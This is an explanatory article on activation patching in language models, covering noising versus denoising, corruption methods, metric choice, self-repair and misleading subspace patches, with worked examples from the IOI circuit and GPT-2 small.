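# How out-of-distribution activations mislead localization in activation patching

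## How activation patching works and why its two directions disagree

Researchers who study language models use activation patching mainly for localization, which means identifying the components or directions in a neural network that are responsible for a behavior. They also call the method causal tracing or interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the researcher attributes the behavior partly to the copied part.

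Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position it keeps a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. An MLP layer is a block of neurons that transforms the information at a single position. The model uses the final residual stream to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

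An activation is the vector of numbers that part of a network computes for a given input. A component is any part whose activation a researcher can swap out, from a whole layer down to a single neuron (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".

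1. Clean run: the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves the activations of the components of interest.
2. Corrupted run: the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. Patched run: the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Later layers then compute their outputs from the altered state.

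If the patched run restores "Paris", the component probably carried information that mattered for the answer. Repeating this run for every head or every layer shows which ones are important.

"Comes back" needs a number. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalize it so that results from different prompts share a scale:

effect = (patched logit difference − corrupted logit difference) ÷ (clean logit difference − corrupted logit difference)

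Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run. The effect is (−2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.25, so patching this component restored a quarter of the behavior. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the behavior completely. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model further from the clean answer. Other metrics sometimes identify different components as important.

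### The running example

The most studied test case for patching is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model was given unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases, and the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

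Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit (a set of connected components that together do a task) of 26 attention heads. Four kinds of head matter for what follows:

- Name mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, "John".
- Negative name mover heads also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to.
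- Backup name mover heads do little of the copying in a normal run and take it over when a researcher knocks out the name movers.

### What a patched run assumes

A patched run mixes activations from two runs. For example, we might run the model on the Colosseum prompt but replace one head's output with its output from the Eiffel Tower prompt. Both prompts are ordinary sentences, but the residual stream may now hold a strong signal for Paris alongside a strong signal for the Colosseum, and perhaps no sentence in the training data ever put the model in that state.

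An activation, or a combination of activations, is out-of-distribution if ordinary inputs do not produce it. Training never shaped how later layers respond to it, so their response may reveal little about what they normally do. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the main risks of patching and warns that a clean value "may be incompatible with the corrupted context". The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for examining the models that score AI outputs during training, includes a similar warning. The warning applies most strongly to zero ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros.

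Localization can produce false positives, where patching identifies a component that plays no part in the behavior on ordinary inputs, and false negatives, where it misses a component that does. Out-of-distribution states can cause either error, but so can the direction of the patch, even in circuits small enough to work out by hand.

### Noising and denoising

The Eiffel Tower example is a case of denoising, in which the researcher copies clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for which ones restore the behavior. In noising, the researcher copies corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for which ones break the behavior. Despite its name, noising need not involve random noise.

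Arrow notation doesn't reliably distinguish denoising from noising, because papers use different conventions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) writes denoising as "clean → corrupt", because activations from the clean run are patched into the corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the same procedure as patching from the corrupted input to the clean one.

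Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit with three components to show that the two directions do not mirror each other. Components A and B feed into C, and C alone determines the output. Each component is 1 when it has its clean value and 0 when it has its corrupted value. If C is an AND gate, it is 1 only when A and B are both 1, and if C is an OR gate, it is 1 when at least one of them is 1.

| Gate | Direction | Start (A, B, C) | After patching A | After patching B | After patching C | Components found |
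|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Denoising | 0, 0, 0 | C = 1 AND 0 = 0 | C = 0 AND 1 = 0 | C = 1 | C only |
| AND | Noising | 1, 1, 1 | C = 0 AND 1 = 0 | C = 1 AND 0 = 0 | C = 0 | A, B and C |
| OR | Denoising | 0, 0, 0 | C = 1 OR 0 = 1 | C = 0 OR 1 = 1 | C = 1 | A, B and C |
| OR | Noising | 1, 1, 1 | C = 0 OR 1 = 1 | C = 1 OR 0 = 1 | C = 0 | C only |

(Heimersheim and Nanda's own paragraph on the OR gate twice prints "denoising" where the logic requires "noising".)

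Denoising gives false negatives for A and B in the AND gate because restoring one input leaves the other at its corrupted value. Noising gives false negatives for them in the OR gate because breaking one input leaves the other intact, which is enough to produce the output.

A little algebra shows when to expect this. Write f(A, B) for the output. Denoising A measures f(1, 0) − f(0, 0), while noising A measures f(1, 1) − f(0, 1). Subtract the denoising effect from the noising effect and the result is

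f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0),

which is the standard definition of an interaction between A and B. It equals +1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate. If C simply adds its inputs, it equals 0 and the two directions agree. So they disagree about A exactly when A's effect depends on what B is doing.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda's second example is also hypothetical, but looks more like a language model. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0, L0H0, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in layer 1, L1N42, detects the mix of "Nobel" and "Peace" at that position and raises the logit of "Prize". No other components matter for this completion. They use random English words as the corrupted prompt.

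Noising finds the whole circuit. Corrupting the head, the neuron or the embedding (the input vector) of either word removes the "Prize" output, so each of these is necessary.

Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace", so it fails for the same reason as restoring only one input to the AND gate. Restoring the neuron's output is enough because the neuron computed that value in the clean run, from a clean head and clean embeddings. A clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of the clean computation before it. A researcher who treated the denoising map as a full list of parts would wrongly conclude that the attention head plays no role in the behavior.

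The difference is clearer when the researcher patches single connections instead of whole components. Denoising only the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the behavior. To keep the behavior while noising everything else, the researcher must leave those two connections clean and also the one from the head to the neuron. Denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit that is sufficient to carry the whole signal, while noising identifies the parts that are necessary.

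The two directions can return different lists of components even when no activation is out of distribution. For example, suppose the corrupted prompt is "World Committee". Denoising the head puts the toy circuit in the state that "Nobel Committee" would produce, and noising the head puts it in the state that "World Peace" would produce. Both phrases occur in ordinary text, so every activation and every combination of activations is natural.

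### Gates in real circuits

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often real circuits behave like gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in automated circuit discovery, where software tests thousands of connections between components and keeps the important ones. Most such software uses noising. The paper adds the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently, to the AND and OR types.

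They first built the gates into a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1, and a function of their sum x determines the gate type. ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, gives an AND gate, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR gate. For the ADDER gate, they raised one head's output to 1.5 and used ReLU(x), so removing one head leaves 1 or 1.5 of the full 2.5.

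They then ran three discovery methods on these toy gates. ACDC removes connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent if the output barely changes. EAP estimates all the effects at once from gradients. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. Under noising, all three found both heads of the AND and ADDER gates. On the OR gate, EAP found neither head, while ACDC and EdgePruning found one of the two. ACDC found only one because once it discards a head, that head stays corrupted and the other becomes essential. Which head survives depends on the search order in ACDC and on the starting values in EdgePruning. Under denoising the pattern reversed, and the methods missed heads of the AND gate instead.

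In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. On the IOI task, the OR connections into a head almost always came from heads with the same function. For instance, several heads that detect the repeated name fed a single S-inhibition head. The AND connections tended to join heads with different functions. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if the labels are meaningful.

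The labels depend on a cutoff because real effects vary in degree. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, additive connections get labeled as AND. Chen and colleagues limit this mislabeling by keeping the two circuits the same size.

Searching in both directions at once made the circuits more complete, in that deleting a combined circuit from the model reduced task performance more than deleting a noising-only circuit of the same size. It did not make the circuits much better at reproducing the model's output. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. With EdgePruning on IOI, at 1,000 connections, pairs of noising-only circuits from different seeds differed in about 90 more places than pairs of combined circuits did.

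### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the best-known OR gate in a language model by accident. They knocked out all the name mover heads at once, expecting the IOI task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, the backup name movers, took over the copying. A researcher who relied on that experiment alone would have concluded that the name movers were unimportant.

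Wang and colleagues suspected dropout as the cause, since it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might reward redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer before and after. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Heimersheim and Nanda concluded that a component that adds X to the answer appears to add about 0.3X when it is noised, which is usually still enough to see.

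The 70% figure comes from one model and one set of factual prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on general text. It found that self-repair was common among later heads, but the share of the lost effect it restored varied from token to token and sometimes exceeded 100%. Possibly 30% of the self-repair involved no backup component. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so this division enlarges everything that remains.

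More recent measurements on IOI show how large the blind spot can be. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs after the removal lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that they compensate for the missing name movers. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

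Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for heads whose ablation effect has grown. This method scored 0.941 at ranking the documented backups above other heads, where 0.5 is chance, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. It requires the researcher to already know the main heads.

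In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, denoising missed most of the name movers, even though the OR gate predicts that it should find them. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the IOI prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference lay two standard deviations from the average. This flagged three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers. Denoising can therefore miss redundant heads too, although the OR gate is a good explanation of why noising misses them.

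Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an account of self-repair that may help here. They argue that the compensating parts do not switch on when something breaks. On their view these parts oppose the main component all the time, in proportion to its signal, and removing the component merely releases the opposition. To test this they varied the main component's signal in steps, from its clean value (λ = 1) to its value on the opposite prompt (λ = −1). A downstream part's contribution followed a straight line,

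E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part's baseline and a negative slope γ marks a counterweight. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the line, all seven as counterweights. The evidence covers few tasks, but the straight line held across the range of values that the main component takes on ordinary prompts. Compensation therefore doesn't depend on pushing that component to an extreme value. Gong and colleagues' figures point the same way, since backups that contribute 0.57 in the intact model are hardly switched off.

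If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the two patching directions agree but both understate the head's effect, whereas with an OR gate they disagree. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference and a counterweight cancels 60% of whatever the head adds. Restoring the head in the corrupted run then raises the logit difference by only 0.4, and breaking it in the clean run lowers it by only 0.4. That would fit Zhang and Nanda's missing name movers, though neither paper tests the connection.

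Partial cancellation also seems to be routine in many newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what consecutive layers add to the residual stream in unpatched runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). Changing the strength of one layer's contribution made the next layer adjust its correction to match. A patch to a single layer in such a model therefore probably loses part of its effect at the next layer. GPT-2 shows no such pattern, so effect sizes from its IOI circuit may not predict a patch's effect in other models well.

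## How corrupted prompts and metrics change what patching finds

Two researchers can patch the same component in the same direction and reach different conclusions if they corrupt the prompt or score the output differently. Zhang and Nanda systematically compared these choices in 2023, using only denoising and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their experiments alone don't show whether the findings hold for noising or for larger models.

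### Gaussian corruption and token replacement

Gaussian corruption uses a single prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and the noise usually has a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. Token replacement instead swaps the key tokens for the same number of similar ones, for example by replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

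The replacement prompt is an ordinary sentence, so every activation in the corrupted run is natural, although the patched run can still combine activations that would not normally occur together. A noised embedding matches no token in the vocabulary and is unlike anything in the model's training.

Meng and colleagues used Gaussian corruption to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with 145 pairs of factual prompts, using each prompt in a pair as the clean one in turn. They restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighboring layers at a time. Gaussian corruption produced a clear peak around layer 16. Under token replacement, the peak barely stood out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the Gaussian peak was two to five times as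 high as the token replacement peak. In these results, a strong case that a narrow band of layers retrieves the fact depends on using Gaussian corruption.

The two methods also gave different results for attention heads. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Token replacement changed the 45 to 01. With logit difference as the metric, token replacement identified five heads and Gaussian corruption identified eight, with only three in common. Four of the five heads from token replacement also appear in circuits that earlier studies found with more elaborate methods.

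### Signs that noise disrupts the circuit

Zhang and Nanda suspected that Gaussian noise removes information and also pushes the model's internal mechanisms out of distribution. They looked for evidence in the IOI circuit by corrupting the second "John" in 500 prompts.

In clean runs, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name, "Mary". Token replacement changed the second "John" to "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, and the attention pattern was the same with the two names switched. Under Gaussian corruption, the name movers put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

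The split alone is weak evidence, because name movers might also divide their attention in an ordinary sentence with no repeated name, such as one with three different names. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally determine where the name movers attend. Under token replacement, this recovered the entire logit difference (1.04 on the normalized scale), but under Gaussian corruption it recovered only 0.49, even though the S-inhibition heads supplied the same clean signal in both cases. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, which the S-inhibition heads cannot correct.

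The third sign is that restoring head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) under Gaussian corruption appeared to hurt the model's performance, even though this head normally helps by signaling that "John" has already occurred. The effect was clearest when Zhang and Nanda measured probability or KL divergence, and it never occurred under token replacement. The head reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared in the corrupted run. That explains why its signal was missing, but not why restoring the clean signal would do harm. Perhaps later layers, which still receive noise from the unpatched components, respond to the signal abnormally.

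Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that Gaussian results are illusory or overly inflated. Gaussian corruption also does not always produce the more concentrated peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement produced a more concentrated peak, by a factor of up to four. On multiplication the two methods nearly matched. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable replacement exists, and noise otherwise.

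Results also depend on how much noise the researcher adds. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than usual, the model can sometimes still produce the right answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore. Meng and colleagues tried noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, and it still disrupted the answer enough for tracing. This only partly addresses the out-of-distribution concern, since a random vector with realistic statistics is still not the embedding of any word.

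Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the noise amplitude in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5, and the circuit they found changed with it. The overlap between circuits was least consistent near 0.2. They argue that changing the amplitude changes what is being measured, because the parts that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one.

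### Retests on newer models

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) retested Gaussian corruption on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. When noise replaced the phrase's embeddings, the model should have continued in English, but in 6 of 10 test cases it produced degenerate text such as repeated characters and HTML tags. The researchers therefore repeated their main measurements using the embeddings of common words, such as "the" and "of", instead of noise.

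Kulumba and colleagues found that most results hardly changed between corruption with Gaussian noise and corruption with common words. When they restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, the two methods agreed within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31. They agreed equally well on the final MLP layer, the largest single contributor. At layer 3, however, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. The researchers attribute the gap to attention heads in the next few layers, which read from the phrase's earlier positions and get no useful information if those positions hold noise. They describe Gaussian corruption as inflating early-layer estimates, but here it produced a false negative, hiding a signal that had partly reached the last position by layer 3.

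The replacement value matters in automated circuit discovery too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for localization methods on models up to Llama-3.1 8B, compared activations from a counterfactual prompt (in effect a corrupted prompt), average activations, and values optimized to do little harm. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a gradient-based method found circuits with an error of 0.03 using counterfactual prompts, against 0.29 using averages and 0.30 using optimized values. But the benchmark also uses counterfactual prompts to score the circuits, which favors circuits found the same way. When checked directly against the known circuit in one test model, the counterfactual version was slightly worse at ranking the true connections, scoring 0.73 against 0.78 and 0.77 for the other two, where 0.5 is chance.

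Méloux and colleagues made a similar comparison in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the greater-than task, using average activations as replacements gave a circuit of 28 connections, while using activations from corrupted prompts gave one of 16. The overlap they report implies that all 16 were among the 28. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits had 24 and 25 connections and differed by only one. In these two cases, at least, the replacement value changed the circuit's size but not its core.

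Changing the corruption can also change individual numbers without changing the conclusion. In vision-language models, *Where To Look?* (2026) found almost no correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment, both with blurred images and with diffusion-based noise. For one model the correlation changed sign, from 0.042 to −0.022, but both values are close to zero.

Later papers give mixed support to the original factual-recall result. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reran the tracing experiment with Meng and colleagues' settings and found a less stable pattern. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) located recall in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA models but in early attention layers in Qwen models. A peak in one model therefore doesn't reliably show where another model recalls facts, whatever the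 corruption method.

Papers still differ on whether to use noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) avoids it because of the out-of-distribution problem, while *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adds Gaussian noise at three standard deviations.

### Which tokens to corrupt

Patching can find different heads with different corrupted prompts, even when the prompts are all ordinary sentences. In a second IOI experiment, Zhang and Nanda kept the third name and replaced the first two with random names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". Using logit difference as the metric, patching found all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads. Earlier, when they corrupted the second "John" instead, patching found most of the S-inhibition heads and missed most of the name movers.

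The results differ because the two corrupted prompts require different things to restore "Mary". When the corrupted prompt reads "John and Mary … Mary", both names are still in the sentence, so the S-inhibition heads can restore "Mary" by redirecting the name movers' attention. When it reads "Alice and Bob … John", there is no "Mary" to attend to, and only a head whose clean output already carries the name can restore it. Patching with the first prompt therefore shows how the model chooses a name, while patching with the second shows where it copies the name to the output. Neither result is wrong, but a researcher who used only one of these prompts would miss part of the circuit.

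The table below adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list of options for the clean prompt "John and Mary … John", whose answer is "Mary".

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The answer becomes "Alice", still in second place | The identity of the name |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer becomes "John", still in second place | The identity of the name, but not its position |
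| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes "John", now in first place | Both the identity and the position of the name |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Detection of the repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and no name occurs twice | All the parts that handle names |

They suggest small prompt changes for exploration, since these isolate what each component responds to, and broad changes for confirming a complete circuit. Patching cannot reveal a component that responds identically to both prompts. For example, swapping one landmark for another will not reveal the components that register that the answer should be a city.

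### Patching several layers at once

The factual-recall plots above show the effect of restoring five MLP layers together. This technique, called sliding-window patching, can make a behavior look more localized than patching single layers does. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of each window with the sum of its layers' separate effects, using Gaussian corruption and probability as the metric, as Meng and colleagues had. The peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak summed effect for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, respectively.

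An AND gate produces this kind of interaction. The layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. A wide patch also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. A peak at layer 16 in such a plot therefore reflects a group of layers centered there. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first. The peak was weak in their single-layer plots.

### How probability misses components

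The simplest metric is the probability of the right answer. Its main flaw is that it cannot fall below zero, which makes it hard to detect components that lower the answer's score.

Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, was detected using the logit difference but missed using probability on the same prompts. In the token-replacement run, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's threshold for a negative head was two standard deviations below the mean effect, or 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Patching a head would have had to remove nearly all the remaining probability to reach that threshold, and head 11.10 scored −0.022.

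A more thorough corruption makes matters worse. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005, and patching with probability as the metric did not detect either negative name mover. Gaussian corruption left the probability at 0.13, so negative heads had more room to lower it. The corruption method and the metric therefore have to suit each other.

Probability also distorts the size of positive effects, because it depends exponentially on the logits. If a patch raises a component's contribution from 2 to 4 logits, the probability can rise from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 27% to 73%, depending on where it started. The logit difference is a more natural unit because the residual stream is a sum of contributions. A component that adds a fixed amount to the logit difference usually gets about the same credit whatever the other components contribute.

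The choice of corruption method and metric can change a study's conclusion. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of MLP patches at the last subject token with their effect at the middle subject tokens. Under Gaussian corruption, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. Under token replacement, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. Much of the support for the claim that GPT-2 XL processes facts mainly at the last subject token therefore comes from the probability metric.

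### How logit difference rewards damage

The logit difference can also give a false positive. Suppose it is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that disrupts the model so badly that every token gets the same logit brings the difference to 0. The normalized effect is then (0 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.5, which counts as 50% recovery even though the patch hasn't restored anything.

A toy example with a vocabulary of 100 tokens shows how other metrics behave in this case. "Mary" and "John" have logits of 6 and 3 in the clean run and 3 and 6 in the corrupted run, and every other token has a logit of 0. One patch brings both names to 4.5, which is a real step toward the clean state. Another patch sets all 100 logits to 0.

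| Metric | Recovery when both names reach 4.5 | Recovery when all logits are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 39% | −4% |
| Log probability of "Mary" | 71% | −45% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 79% | −41% |

Only the logit difference fails to separate the two patches. The damage does lower the probability of "Mary", but only slightly, because it started at 4%.

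This false positive arises because the wrong answer scores much higher than the right one in the corrupted run, as it does under the token replacement that Zhang and Nanda recommend. The corrupted prompt "John and Mary … Alice" gives little basis for choosing either name, so its logit difference should start near 0, and flattening the output would barely change it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' scores separately, to see whether the right answer's score rose or only the wrong answer's fell.

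### Reading several metrics together

Log probability avoids the 50% artifact and compresses changes less than probability does when the right answer's probability is near zero. But it levels off once the model is nearly certain of the right answer, and it cannot distinguish a component that favors "Mary" from one that favors names in general. The logit difference cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, which is the main reason both papers prefer it.

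Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right answer first. It misses a component that recovers most of the lost performance but leaves the wrong answer on top, and it overrates one whose small effect is just enough to put the right answer first. Accuracy is therefore better for a final check of a whole circuit than for finding its parts.

KL divergence compares the full output distribution with that of the clean run. If P is the clean distribution and Q the one being tested, it is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P ÷ Q). It captures any departure from clean behavior, including too high a score for the right answer, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. It can become infinite when a tiny probability is rounded to zero, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports happening with Pythia-160M. Where that paper could use KL divergence, the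 conclusions matched those from logit or probability differences.

Probability sometimes gives a cleaner result than logit difference. Zhang and Nanda also tested a small model that completes Python documentation. Using logit difference with Gaussian corruption, they found seven heads with positive effects at the last position, along with several negative and early-layer heads. Using probability, they found only the two heads that earlier work had identified as moving the answer to the output.

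Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring every patch with several metrics, which adds little compute because most of it goes to running the model. When the results conflict, they trust the logit difference most. If the logit difference rises while the right answer's log probability falls, as in the flattened example, the patch has probably damaged the model.

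## Subspace patches that work through a pathway the model does not use

An activation usually carries several kinds of information, and many researchers think that a model represents each kind as a direction in activation space. A subspace patch is meant to isolate one kind by replacing the activation only along one or a few directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as intended while working through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. This false positive depends on an out-of-distribution activation.

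### The patch formula

Let v be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The dot product p_A = v · act_A measures how far the activation on prompt A extends along v, and p_B does the same for prompt B. Patching from A into B along v gives

patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v.

The result matches A along v and matches B in every perpendicular direction.

Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. The objective measures only the effect on the output, not how the patch produces it.

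A patch along v can only work if the two prompts differ along v and if a change along v can affect the output. A direction that the model really uses has both properties. The trouble is that v can also get them from two unrelated directions:

- A disconnected direction varies with the input but never affects the output, because no later part of the network responds to it.
- A dormant direction can affect the output, but its value is the same (or nearly so) on all ordinary inputs.

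Patching along either one alone does nothing. But suppose v is their sum, divided by √2 to give it length 1, and the two prompts differ by d along the disconnected direction. Then p_A − p_B = d/√2, and the patch adds

(d/√2) v = (d/2) × (disconnected + dormant).

The patch moves the activation by d/2 along the dormant direction, even though both prompts had the same value there. This movement changes the output, although the difference between the prompts comes from the other direction.

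### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the hidden state is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0, the second is dormant because its activation is 0 on every real input, and the third carries the signal.

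Now take x = 1 and patch in activations from x′ = 3, whose hidden state is (3, 0, 3).

| What the patch replaces | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

In the last row, p_A − p_B = 3/√2 − 1/√2 = √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0). The output is then 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit, which still holds its old value of 1. The patch changes the output by replacing one direction within the first two units, even though replacing both units completely has no effect.

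### MLP layer 8 in GPT-2 small

MLP layers can contain many such combinations. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix maps their activations to the 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are disconnected. These dimensions can still vary with whatever information the layer receives from the residual stream. The output matrix can also write in any direction of the stream, including directions that other components use to pass information.

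Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the IOI circuit. MLP layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task. The signal between those heads mainly encodes position, that is, whether to avoid the first or the second name. The prompts in each test pair differed only in the order of the first two names, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary" instead. A successful patch reverses the position signal, so the model answers "John".

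Their main measure is the fractional decrease in logit difference:

decrease = 1 − (patched logit difference ÷ clean logit difference).

A value of 100% means that the patch removed the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model prefers the repeated name on average. A negative value means that the patch strengthened the preference for the right name. A second measure was how often the patch flipped the model's prediction.

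To test for a hidden pathway, they split the DAS direction into a disconnected part, which the output matrix maps to zero, and the remainder, then patched along the remainder alone. If the model uses the DAS direction, this should work about as well as the original patch.

| Patch | Decrease in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP layer 8: without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
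| MLP layer 8: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. The 13.5% that remained suggests that the rest of the direction was only approximately dormant. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model give the right answer.

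The residual stream direction, taken at the last token after layer 8, kept nearly all its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that does not affect where the name movers attend. They chose that part because no direction at this point in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component. They also confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to this direction on ordinary prompts. MLP layer 8 writes very little to it on those prompts, but writes a strong position signal to it when patched.

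Overfitting is unlikely to explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used names, objects and sentence templates that DAS had not seen in training. The result also held for 100-dimensional subspaces, where the MLP patch's effect fell from 62% to 17% when the researchers patched the disconnected and remaining parts as separate directions. Doing the same in the residual stream left the effect about as strong (190% and 200%).

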